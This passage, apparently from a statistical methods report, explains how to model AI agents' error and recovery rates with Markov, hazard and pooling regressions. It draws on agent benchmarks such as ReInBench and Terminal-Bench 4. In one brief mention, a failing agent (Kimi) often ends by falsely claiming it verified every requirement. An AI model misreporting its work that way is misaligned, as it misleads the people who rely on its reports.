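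λ/(λ+μ) · (1 − exp(−10(λ+μ))) = 0.37.

Treating each visible change as one error in ten steps of exposure would give an error rate of 0.037, less than a third of the true rate.

Jackson's msm package is designed for such data. It arranges the intensities in a matrix Q and calculates the probability of each state after t steps as the matrix exponential exp(tQ), which accounts for all the paths a run could have taken between checks. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over successive checks. It no longer splits into a separate factor for each type of transition, because the chance of finding a run in error depends on both λ and μ. If the logs record every transition, msm offers no advantage, and its assumption of constant or piecewise-constant rates is a limitation.

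Jackson shows that the method works if the check times are fixed in advance or if each check is scheduled based on the state at the previous one. It fails if the decision to check depends on the current state, as it would if annotators labelled only the steps that returned an error message.

Wrong labels are another problem, because one mislabelled step can create both a false error and a false recovery. Jackson's main example uses heart-transplant patients who had roughly yearly scans for a disease of the coronary arteries. A simple model estimated that patients with mild disease recovered at a rate of 0.23 per year, although doctors believe the disease is irreversible. Jackson then fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which treats the true state as unknown and each scan as an imperfect reading of it. With recovery ruled out, this model attributed the apparent recoveries to misdiagnosis and estimated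 a 17.5% chance that a scan misses mild disease.

Agents do recover from errors, so a hidden Markov model of their runs would have to distinguish real recoveries from apparent ones caused by mislabeled steps. This is hard with noisy labels alone. Hand-checking some of the labels would help, and msm lets the analyst mark those observations as known to be correct.

A scoring rule can also make recovery impossible to see. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models chains of up to eight tool calls and compared every call with a fixed correct sequence. Each tool transformed a number using constants that the model never saw, so after one wrong call the model lacked the information it needed to get back to the correct numbers. None of the 580 later steps that could have shown a return to the correct sequence did so, and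 0.006 returns were expected by chance.

Noorain and colleagues fitted a three-state model with recovery anyway. Its severity parameter, the proportional loss of accuracy after an error, had to be exactly 1 under this scoring rule, but the fit returned 0.92 for one AI model and 0.73 for another. The standard diagnostics for the fitting algorithm showed no problems. Scoring each call against the value the AI model actually held reduced the estimated severity to 0.15 and 0.32. Before fitting a recovery rate, an analyst should therefore check that the scoring rule can record a recovery.

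### Few events and shared coefficients

Most agent datasets have plenty of steps but few recoveries, which limits how many covariates the recovery regression can include. *msm models with covariates*, from Jackson's course on the package, suggests that 37 transitions might support three covariates but probably not ten. By the standard-error formula, if 37 recoveries are split evenly between two scaffolds, the 95% interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by 1.9 to the ratio multiplied by 1.9. If they are split evenly among eleven models, the factor for comparing any two is about 4.5, so an estimated ratio of 2 would be compatible with anything from 0.4 to 9.

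In the extreme case, one group has no events at all. *Shared coefficients and shared baseline* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2026) follows more than 17,000 people as they develop up to three metabolic conditions. Only four people went from none to three between visits, and all four were men. The estimated ratio for men against women was more than 362,000, and the software warned that the true maximum might be infinite. For an agent with no recorded recoveries, the estimated recovery ratio would instead head towards zero.

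Therneau and Atkinson solve it by sharing coefficients. They assume that being male has the same effect on the moves from no conditions to one, two or three, which lowers the ratio to a sensible 1.2. With agent data, an analyst who has separate error states for failed tool calls and false beliefs could similarly assume that a model has the same effect on recovery from both, while giving each its own baseline. Transitions that share a coefficient must be fitted in one regression, with their rows stacked in one table and a column for the type of transition. The table of intervals and possible exits already has this layout.

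The assumption that transitions share coefficients can be wrong. When Jackson forced donor age and heart disease to have common effects on similar transitions in the transplant data, the model fitted significantly worse. *msm models with covariates* describes a shared effect that slightly improves a standard measure of fit, but advises keeping the effects separate if they arise through different mechanisms. Treating the groups as random effects also stabilises the estimates, by pulling extreme values towards the average without forcing them to be equal.

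The msm package can also constrain one coefficient to be the negative of another. For agents, this would mean that a model which halves the error rate also doubles the recovery rate. The constraint saves one parameter per model and seems plausible if both rates reflect a single underlying ability.

### A hazard regression on 84,540 agent runs

Regressions of this kind are still rare for agents. The largest example here is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, which adapts the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. The study varied the persona in the prompt, whether agents saw what others had done, and whether they had to question themselves before acting. It tested eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and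 Claude 3 Haiku.

The regression is the logistic discrete-time model with a separate baseline for each step. Its coefficients describe the claim, so a positive coefficient means the agent gives in sooner.

| Comparison | Coefficient β | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona, against adult | 2.157 | 8.65 |
| Senior persona, against adult | 1.723 | 5.60 |
| No age given, against adult | −0.102 | 0.90 |
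| Persona likes the treat, against craves it | −0.807 | 0.45 |
| Persona neutral about the treat, against craves it | −1.331 | 0.26 |
| No attitude given, against craves it | −1.439 | 0.24 |
| Self-questioning required, against optional | 0.093 | 1.10 |
| Agent alone, against seeing others' actions | −0.009 | 0.99 |

The persona had by far the largest effect. Requiring agents to question themselves made them slightly more likely to claim early, and seeing other agents made no clear difference (p = 0.51). The study assigned these conditions in a full factorial design, so its results are stronger evidence that the prompts caused the differences than a comparison of existing logs would be.

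The odds ratios overstate the intensity ratios where claims are common. If an adult persona claimed with probability 0.06 at some step, an odds ratio of 8.65 would give the child persona a probability of 0.36, and the intensity ratio would be about 7.1.

A more serious concern is that the published formula gives all eight models the same baseline, which each model's coefficient scales up or down. The same study reports that the models' risks follow different patterns over time. GPT-4o-mini's risk stayed low throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose both early and late. A separate baseline for each model would fit these patterns better, and 84,540 runs are probably enough to estimate most of these baselines.

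The regression covers only one transition, the claim, so it has no recovery rate to estimate.

### ReInBench

ReInBench (Duan and colleagues, October 2026) covers both errors and recoveries, and is one of the few agent datasets that record every error in both successful and failed runs. Most of its runs come from OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in web browsers and desktop applications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 attempted largely the same OSWorld-Verified tasks, and newer models have since replaced all three. The remaining runs are GPT-5's attempts at tasks on live websites, using a scaffold called SeeAct.

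Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated each run independently. Three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole run again and settled the labels together. For each error, the annotation gives the step where the error began, what would count as recovery, and the step, if any, where the agent recovered.

| | Runs | Errors | Recoveries | Errors per run | Share recovered | Recovery odds |
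|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 1.93 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 (web tasks) | 273 | 201 | 66 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Duan and colleagues report these counts and shares but no rate regression. The counts alone are enough to fit a Poisson regression of errors, with the number of runs as exposure, and a logistic regression of whether each error ended in recovery. With the AI model as the only covariate, both reduce to ratios of the figures in the table. GPT-5 is best left out because its scaffold and tasks also differ.

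| | Ratio of errors per run | Recovery odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 against Claude 3.7 | 0.52 (0.46 to 0.60) | 2.31 (1.75 to 3.04) |
| Kimi K2.5 against Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.92) | 0.81 (0.58 to 1.12) |

Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 and had more than twice the odds of recovering from each one. Kimi made fewer errors than Sonnet 4.5, but it is unclear whether it recovers less often or about equally often. On the tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4% and Kimi from 52.7%. Restricting the comparison to these tasks leaves the odds ratio between the two Claude models unchanged at 2.3 and lowers Kimi's odds ratio relative to Sonnet 4.5 to 0.62, so Kimi may recover less often.

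These results also count against the assumption that a model's recovery ratio is the reciprocal of its error ratio. The two Claude models roughly fit this assumption, since 1/0.52 is 1.9. But Kimi's error ratio of 0.78 would predict a recovery ratio of 1.28, which is outside the interval for its recovery ratio.

Errors per run and recovery odds are only proxies for λ and μ. The number of errors in a run is the error rate multiplied by the number of working steps. If Kimi's runs had 22% fewer working steps than Sonnet 4.5's, the two models would have the same error rate. The recovery odds compare μ with the rate at which errors end in other ways, such as the agent stopping or reaching a step limit. An odds ratio of 2.3 could therefore mean that Sonnet 4.5 recovers faster than Claude 3.7, or that its runs are slower to end after an error.

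On the shared tasks, each of the three models had a median recovery time of two steps. If rates are constant, equal recovery times imply that the models leave the error state at the same total rate and differ only in the share of errors that end in recovery. Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate would then be 65.9/45.6 = 1.45 times that of Claude 3.7, and its rate of other endings 0.63 times. This estimate is rough because a median in whole steps is coarse and the 78-step recovery shows that the rates are not constant. Still, it suggests that the intensity ratio for recovery could be well below 2.3.

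Duan and colleagues have released their data. If it includes the length of each run, an analyst can use working steps instead of runs, and recoveries per error step instead of recovery odds, to fit the proportional-intensity model itself. Of the 659 recoveries in OSWorld, 600 have a clear beginning and end. The other 59 would need a likelihood that allows for uncertain transition times.

The number of runs also differs between models. Duan and colleagues selected 360 runs from each Claude model and 356 from Kimi. They then removed 56 runs from Claude 3.7, 21 from Sonnet 4.5 and 13 from Kimi because their annotations were incomplete or inconsistent. If runs with many errors were harder to annotate, the table understates how often Claude 3.7 errs.

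The intervals also treat errors as independent, but the errors seem to cluster. If errors were independent and occurred at each model's average rate, about 454 of the 1,259 runs would have none. Duan and colleagues count 727 runs with errors, leaving 532 without. A negative binomial, a standard model for clustered counts, would match that excess with a variance 1.3 to 1.4 times as large as under independence for Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi. The interval for Kimi's error ratio would stay below 1 unless the variance were 2.4 times as large. The interval for the recovery odds ratio between the two Claude models would still exclude 1 if the variance were nine times as large.

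Recoveries within a run may also depend on each other. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues interpret this as agents learning from their first recovery. But a type of error that an agent has already recovered from is likely to be an easy one, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. The recovery rate for later errors of all types was 56.8%, only slightly above the 51.7% for all errors in the dataset. A regression on the error intervals could include both the type of error and whether the agent had already recovered from one of that type. If the coefficient for prior recovery stayed large after controlling for error type, the case for learning would be stronger.

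## Separating the effects of model, scaffold, tools and task

GPT-5 was the only model in ReInBench that ran on web tasks and the only one that ran in its scaffold, so the regressions on that dataset left it out. Agent data have many such gaps, and they determine whether a regression can separate a model's effect on error and recovery rates from the effects of its scaffold, tools and tasks.

### Coding the covariates

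Each version of a model needs its own level in the regression, because versions in one family can behave differently. The analyst can still use what the versions have in common by nesting them within families, with a term for each family and a deviation from it for each version. If the data include only one version of a family, these two terms can't be estimated separately.

Model and scaffold labels are often incomplete. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 leaderboard runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. Developers did not disclose the model in 34 runs, and another 23 runs combined several models. Bulut also predicted each run's ability from other runs. When another run had the same model and scaffold labels, the 95% interval contained the true value only 58% of the time, so the labels probably did not capture real differences, such as a newer scaffold version.

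Reasoning effort has ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, but one model's "high" may not match another's, so it is safest to treat effort as part of the model, as in "GPT-5 at medium effort". But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) caution in *Finding the Right Fit* that the same label may not give the same thinking budget in every scaffold. The number of reasoning tokens an agent used is a poor substitute for the effort label, because an agent in trouble may think for longer.

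The scaffold can enter as a label or as a set of features. A label is enough to compare whole scaffolds. Features are more useful to an engineer, who wants to know whether a command timeout or a retry rule makes the difference. These are some of the settings in the four scaffolds that Li and colleagues compared:

| Scaffold | Tools | Default command timeout | Limit on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 5 | Yes | 500 steps, plus a stuck detector |
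| DeepSeek Harness | 26 | Yes | None |
| PI | 4 | No | None |
| openJiuwen | 7 | Yes (300 seconds) | 8 outer rounds |

PI is the only scaffold without a timeout, so the "no timeout" column is identical to the "PI" column. The "no timeout" coefficient would include the effects of everything else unique to PI. Four scaffolds allow at most three separate contrasts, however many features the analyst records.

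Tools raise the same problem because each scaffold comes with its own. On one of their three benchmarks, Li and colleagues gave every scaffold fourteen extra tools for operating a computer. Within a scaffold, the tool set changes only when the benchmark does, so the data can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the benchmark.

The most thorough way to code tasks is to give each one its own level, which removes all differences in difficulty between tasks. The regression then can't separate the average effect of a task category from the effects of its individual tasks, but it can still show whether a scaffold helps more in one category than in another. For example, with the model Kimi K3, openJiuwen scored 24.8 points higher than PI on 19 life-science tasks and 2.3 points lower on 18 computing and mathematics tasks.

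### Additive effects and interactions

The additive model has one equation for each rate:

log λ = a + b(model) + b(scaffold) + b(tools) + b(task)

log μ = a′ + b′(model) + b′(scaffold) + b′(tools) + b′(task) + b′(error type)

Effort is part of the model here. Each b or b′ is the logarithm of an intensity ratio relative to a reference level. In the first equation, b(scaffold) describes how much more or less often an agent errs per working step when only the scaffold changes. In the second, b′(scaffold) describes how much faster or slower the agent corrects an error of a given type. Both equations assume that changing the scaffold multiplies the rate by the same factor for every model.

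That assumption can easily fail. Suppose one scaffold returns only "invalid call" when a model leaves out an argument, and another names the missing argument. The recovery rates might be:

| Recovery rate μ | Terse messages | Detailed messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Model Y | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.0 |

If X's ratio also applied to Y, Y's recovery rate would rise only to 0.055. An interaction term g′(model, scaffold) in the second equation lets the ratio differ between models. Here exp(g′) is Y's intensity ratio divided by X's, 3.0/1.1 = 2.7. The equation for λ needs its own interaction, because one model can use a scaffold's tool correctly while another keeps calling it wrongly. With that interaction included, b(model) compares models only in the reference scaffold.

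Estimating interactions takes a lot of data. With 30 recoveries in each of the four cells, the standard error of g′ is √(4/30) = 0.37, so the 95% interval runs from half the estimated ratio to twice it. Interactions in pass rates are also hard to estimate. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on compliance with banking rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy. Even with 156 cases in every cell, the overall test for interaction gave only p = 0.07.

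### When the data cannot separate the effects

GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors on ReInBench's web tasks, against 54.8% for the other models on computer tasks. It ran only at medium effort, in the SeeAct scaffold and on those web tasks. The columns for GPT-5, SeeAct and web tasks are therefore identical, so the regression can estimate only the sum of their coefficients. Most regression software drops two of the three columns, and the remaining coefficient combines all three effects, even if it is labelled "GPT-5".

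The labelling also differs, because the web runs came without screenshots and Duan and colleagues had to judge recovery from action feedback and details of the selected page elements. If that made some recoveries harder to confirm, part of the gap comes from how recovery was labelled.

Two more sets of runs would separate the effects of model, scaffold and task, if these effects are additive and the labelling is consistent. Running GPT-5 on the computer tasks, in a scaffold already tested with another model on those tasks, would show the effect of the model. Running GPT-5 in that same scaffold on the web tasks would show the effect of the tasks. The remaining difference would be the effect of the SeeAct scaffold.

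Labour economists met this problem when they tried to divide wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. *Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains that if workers never change jobs, a high wage could reflect either one. Economists therefore compare the wages of workers who move between firms. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) describes how to find a group of workers and firms linked by these moves. The group starts with one worker, then adds every firm where that worker has been employed, then everyone who has worked at those firms, and so on until it stops growing.

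For agents, models correspond to workers and scaffolds to firms. A design is *connected* if this procedure reaches every model and scaffold in the comparison. Both grids of error rates below have five filled cells, but only the first is connected.

| Connected | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.04 | 0.08 | |
| Model B | | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Model C | | | 0.05 |

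| Not connected | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.04 | 0.08 | |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.06 | |
| Model C | | | 0.05 |

In the first grid, models A and C never share a scaffold, but they can be compared because each shares one with B. C errs 0.05/0.03 = 1.67 times as often as B in scaffold 3, and B errs 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 times as often as A in scaffold 2, so C errs 1.67 × 0.75 = 1.25 times as often as A. Comparing them through B adds uncertainty. With 20 errors in every cell, the 95% interval for this ratio extends by a factor of 2.4 in each direction, compared with 1.9 if A and C had shared a scaffold. In the second grid, C's rate of 0.05 could come from an error-prone model in a good scaffold or a reliable model in a poor one.

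The first grid can't test for interactions, though, because an additive regression with three models and three scaffolds has five free parameters and fits the five cells exactly. Testing for interactions requires a closed loop, such as two models that both ran in the same two scaffolds. The second grid has one, so it can test whether models A and B respond differently to scaffolds 1 and 2.

A grid can also be connected for the error rate λ but not for the recovery rate μ. A cell with many errors and no recoveries helps to estimate λ, but it doesn't give a finite recovery ratio to link its neighbours.

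Treating models and scaffolds as random effects produces an estimate for each of them even in a disconnected grid. But *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) notes that the quality of these estimates still depends on how well the grid is connected. In Bulut's leaderboard data, 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so for most runs the division of credit between model and scaffold depends largely on the assumed distribution of the random effects. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a core where every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. This left 35 of the 166 runs, and the scaffolds' apparent share of the variation in ability fell from 38% to 14%.

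### Sixty-six configurations

Li and colleagues avoided most of these gaps by running the agents themselves. They tested each of the four scaffolds with five models on three sets of tasks: TUA-Bench (120 general terminal tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional workflows) and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. These tests account for 60 configurations, and the other six pair GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code on each of the three benchmarks.

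The number of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks passed, out of 63, was:

| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude's pass rate was 7.9 percentage points higher than GPT's in OpenHands and 30.2 points lower in PI. Claude's odds of passing relative to GPT's were 4.8 times as high in OpenHands as in PI, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 13 if the runs are independent. This is one of 60 contrasts possible in the table, so its size is probably somewhat exaggerated.

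The best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. Only Kimi did best in the same scaffold, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, and GPT never did best in Codex. Higher spending did not reliably raise pass rates. GPT passed 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

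To find out why, Li and colleagues coded all 192 signs of failure that the agent could have acted on in ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs. Each pair used the same model and task, with one run in OpenHands and the other in PI. The model itself initiated the response to 180 of the signs. In 133 cases it diagnosed the problem or applied a targeted patch, which resolved the problem in 116 of those cases (87%). Agents responded with a diagnosis or targeted patch to 81% of the signs in runs that passed, compared with 56% in runs that failed.

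These models repair errors well enough that much depends on whether the scaffold reports failures to them. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi started the image editor GIMP from the command line without including a command to quit, so GIMP waited for input indefinitely. In PI, which has no default timeout, Kimi received no further message and the run reached its 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell returned a timeout after 300 seconds, and Kimi then diagnosed the problem and passed. Across Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench, 34 PI runs ended with a command that never returned. GPT set its own timeouts on 56–67% of its shell commands in PI, which may be part of why PI suits it.

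OpenHands prevents recovery in a different way. Its stuck detector ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action, which happened in 55 runs. In 48 of these, Kimi kept sending an edit command without the required content. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

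These mechanisms would affect different parts of a rate regression. A scaffold's stuck detector raises δ, the rate at which errors end in failure, because the scaffold is part of the agent, whereas a deadline set by the benchmark right-censors the run. If time is counted in steps, half an hour in a hung command adds only one step of error exposure and would barely lower PI's estimated recovery rate. Measuring exposure in seconds would show the delay.

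Some of the poor scores have less to do with either mechanism. Errors in the model provider's data stream cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench, and Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures. They attribute the failures to the scaffold's lack of resilience, which is fair if other scaffolds would have retried. Recording such interruptions as a separate exit would keep them from counting as Kimi's inability to recover.

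A signal also has to reveal the actual error. In 35 of its 45 failures in openJiuwen on Terminal-Bench, Kimi ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. OpenJiuwen prompted it to check its work again on 54 of the 63 tasks, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read.

Since they counted one run per task, they could not measure how much results vary when the same agent repeats a task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every task four times and also found that the better model could change with the scaffold. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in the Codex scaffold but lost by 32% to 63% in the OpenCode scaffold. The paper also measured how often agents finished normally with something to grade. Kimi K2.7 in Codex did so 17.6 points less often on the SWE-bench tasks than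 the separate averages for model and scaffold would predict, and 14.4 points more often on LOCA-Bench, a test of long-context planning. Over six benchmarks these differences nearly cancelled out, to 0.1 points, so a regression without task type would have missed them.

### Whether additive abilities contradict the reversals

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that an agent's ability is the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. If θ_m and θ_s are the two abilities and β_j is the difficulty of task j, then

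log odds of success = θ_m + θ_s − β_j.

They fitted this to public results from coding benchmarks and predicted the results of agents whose model and scaffold each appeared in the data, but never together. On SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time. Predicting from each task's average pass rate alone gave 85.2%, and a model fitted to all the results gave 94.9%.

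The additive model predicts well, but this result is a weak test of additivity. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, the score on held-out results fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. Most of the score comes from differences in task difficulty and model strength. The data also provided few opportunities to detect a failure of additivity, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined analysis appeared only once, and a scaffold's estimated ability can always be adjusted to fit a single run.

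Bulut tested additivity by adding a term for each model–scaffold pair. The term was needed on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the scaffolds and models overlap much more. But the additive part still predicted new pairs with average errors of 7.4 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively. Averaging the same model's other runs did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so including the scaffold's average effect improved the predictions little.

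The Terminal-Bench 4 results from Li and colleagues are consistent with this. Adding a model effect and a scaffold effect to the overall pass rate reproduces the 20 scores in the table with an average error of 4.6 points. If each run passed or failed independently, chance could produce about half of the remaining variation. But the additive fit puts GPT 13 points ahead of Claude in every scaffold and underestimates Claude in OpenHands by 15 points. Because it is additive, it also gives every model the same best scaffold, openJiuwen, which is correct only for Kimi.

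The two results are compatible. Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's can forecast an untested agent's approximate pass rate, because pass rates depend mostly on the model. This method is a poor guide to which scaffold suits a particular model, since that depends on the small interaction between the two, which the sum leaves out. That interaction may grow, and Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may fail as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

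Neither result shows whether effects on λ and μ are additive. A scaffold that doubled μ for both agents in the earlier example would raise B's pass rate more than A's, so the pass rates would show a slight interaction even though the recovery rates had none. The reverse can also happen if a scaffold makes one model err more often but recover more easily, leaving its pass rate hardly changed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved pass rates by at most 8 points but token costs by a factor of up to 40, and that patterns of failure differed between scaffolds.

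A rate regression should start with additive effects and include the model-by-scaffold interaction wherever the grid has closed loops, such as two models that were each run with the same two scaffolds. Scaffolds may also suit some tasks better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that ability varies more across combinations of task and scaffold (a standard deviation of 1.03) than across combinations of benchmark, model and scaffold (0.55).

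### Causes and associations

Leaderboard coefficients are associations, because teams choose which model to put in which scaffold, often tune one to the other and decide which results to submit. In Ge and colleagues' data, scaffolds that appeared once with a strong model tended to receive high ability estimates. Bulut therefore does not treat any of the leaderboard effects as causal. *Do Firm Effects Add Up?* (2026) makes the same distinction in economics. It gives the conditions under which firm effects describe the wage changes of workers who changed firms, and the further conditions under which they give the causal effect of moving a randomly chosen worker.

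When researchers run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, with the same limits, the difference in results between two scaffolds is the causal effect of replacing one with the other, for those models and tasks. The comparison of Claude in OpenHands and PI comes close to this, apart from random variation between runs and possible differences in the thinking budget. It does not show which component caused the difference. The timeout explanation is plausible because Li and colleagues traced it through matched runs, but testing it would require rerunning the tasks with a 300-second timeout in PI.

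In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) did this kind of experiment on medical tasks. They ran five models in five scaffolds three times each, then built a simple scaffold in which they could switch off context management, planning or direct access to tools while leaving the rest unchanged. Hiding the tools behind a search function, which is supposed to save context, sometimes used more tokens or lowered accuracy. The change in results from switching off one feature is that feature's causal effect, at least within that scaffold.

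Recovery rates need careful interpretation even in a well-designed experiment, because only agents that have erred can recover. Suppose an agent makes 50 easy errors, which take 2 steps each to correct, and 50 hard ones, which take 10. Its recovery rate is 100 recoveries in 600 steps, or 0.17 per step. A new scaffold prevents 40 of the easy errors and changes nothing else, so the rate falls to 60/520 = 0.12. The scaffold caused this drop by leaving a larger share of hard errors, although the agent still corrects each type of error as quickly as before.

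Adding error type to the regression helps if the types capture the difference in difficulty. A better solution is to save the state of a run just after an error and continue from there in both scaffolds, much as Dokme and colleagues restarted agents from saved states. Both scaffolds then start from the same errors, and the difference in μ is the effect of the scaffold on recovery.

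## Partial pooling when recoveries are rare

Restarting agents from a saved error allows a fair comparison of recovery rates only if enough of them recover. When Dokme and colleagues restarted 12 models just after 129 different errors, the models corrected the error without help in only 28 of 1,437 runs. GPT-6.1-sol made 16 of the 28 corrections. The runs covered 34 combinations of model and environment, and 22 of these had no corrections.

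That study is an extreme case, but recoveries are generally scarcer than errors, because an agent can recover only from an error it has made and doesn't recover from all of them. Duan and colleagues labelled 1,403 errors and 725 recoveries. Chen and colleagues' game tasks had 179 recoveries across six models, or only about 30 per model. Recoveries are also divided among more groups, because the recovery regression includes the type of error as well as the model, scaffold, tools and task.

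### Why separate estimates fail

A *cell* is one combination of model, scaffold and task. On Duan and colleagues' computer tasks, each model attempted most tasks once, so a cell has on average 1.2 errors and 0.67 recoveries. Many cells have no recoveries, so their estimated recovery rate is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The log ratio of two cells' recovery rates is infinite if one rate is zero and undefined if both are.

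A count of zero in a small cell is also weak evidence of a low rate. If the recovery rate is μ, the chance of seeing no recovery in T error steps is exp(−μT), which stays above 5% while μ is below about 3/T. Seeing no recoveries in 4 steps is therefore compatible with any rate up to 0.75 per step, whereas seeing none in 120 steps is evidence against any rate above 0.025. Ranking cells by their estimated rates would put the smallest cells at both ends, mostly by chance.

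Some cells have no recoveries because recovery was impossible or could not be recorded. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of their 129 errors could not be undone with the available tools, and no run corrected any of them. In the tool-call chains of Noorain and colleagues, the scoring rule made recovery impossible to record. Such cells are better left out of the recovery regression, because pooling would give them a positive estimated recovery rate.

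### From no pooling to partial pooling

*No pooling* estimates each cell's rate separately. *Complete pooling* gives all cells one common rate, which is stable but hides every difference between agents. *Partial pooling* treats the cells' rates as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution's spread. Each cell's estimate then lies between its observed rate and the average.

The gamma distribution makes the algebra simple. Suppose the recovery rates of many cells follow a Gamma(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to μ^(a−1) · exp(−bμ) and whose mean is a/b. A cell with D recoveries in T error steps has the likelihood μ^D · exp(−μT), as in the regression without pooling. Multiplying the two gives

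μ^(a+D−1) · exp(−(b+T)μ),

which is proportional to a Gamma(a+D, b+T) density. The cell's new estimate is the mean of this distribution, (a+D)/(b+T). It equals a weighted average of the cell's own rate and the overall mean:

(a+D)/(b+T) = w · D/T + (1−w) · a/b, where w = T/(T+b).

A Gamma(3, 10) distribution has a mean of 0.30 recoveries per error step and has the same effect as adding 3 recoveries and 10 error steps to every cell.

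| Recoveries / error steps | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.52) |
| 2 / 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 (0.12 to 0.73) |
| 60 / 120 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.61) |

The second and third cells have the same observed rate, but the second cell's estimate moves most of the way to the average, while the third's hardly moves. The estimate for a cell with no recoveries in 40 steps would fall to 3/50 = 0.06, because going that long without a recovery is evidence of slow recovery.

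*Empirical Bayes* methods get numbers like 3 and 10 by choosing the values of a and b that best explain the counts in all the cells, and then treat those values as known. A fully Bayesian analysis gives a and b their own priors, so the final intervals also include the uncertainty about the spread.

Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tasks include one case where pooling helps and another where it does very little. When they gave the models repair guidance, the 12 models corrected between 0 and 16 of about 38 errors each. These results are proportions of runs, so the prior is a beta distribution instead of a gamma. Matching it to the mean and variance of the 12 results gives it the weight of about 7 runs. Pooling lowers GPT-6.1-sol's estimated correction rate from 42% to 37% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 26% to 24%, and raises gpt-oss-20b's from zero to 2%.

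Without any help, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 9 of 38 errors and the other 11 models corrected none. Because this one outlier determines the estimated spread between models, the same calculation gives a prior worth only 3.5 runs, and GPT-6.1-sol's estimate shrinks only from 24% to 22%. In this case the difference is probably real, since GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without repair guidance and no other model did so in more than 6%.

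### Shrinkage on the log scale

Regressions work with the logarithm of the rate, so they usually assume that the log rates, and not the rates themselves, vary around an average. If the deviations are normal with standard deviation τ, and a group has d recoveries, its own log rate has a sampling variance of about 1/d. The weight on the group's own data is then

τ² / (τ² + 1/d).

With τ = 0.4, a group one standard deviation above the average recovers 1.5 times as fast as the average. The weight on a group's own data is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.20) = 0.44 with 5 recoveries and 0.16/(0.16 + 0.02) = 0.89 with 50. If both groups appear to recover twice as fast as the average, the estimated ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.36 for the group with 5 recoveries and to 1.85 for the group with 50. A group's own data and the average get equal weight when the group has 1/τ² = 6.25 recoveries.

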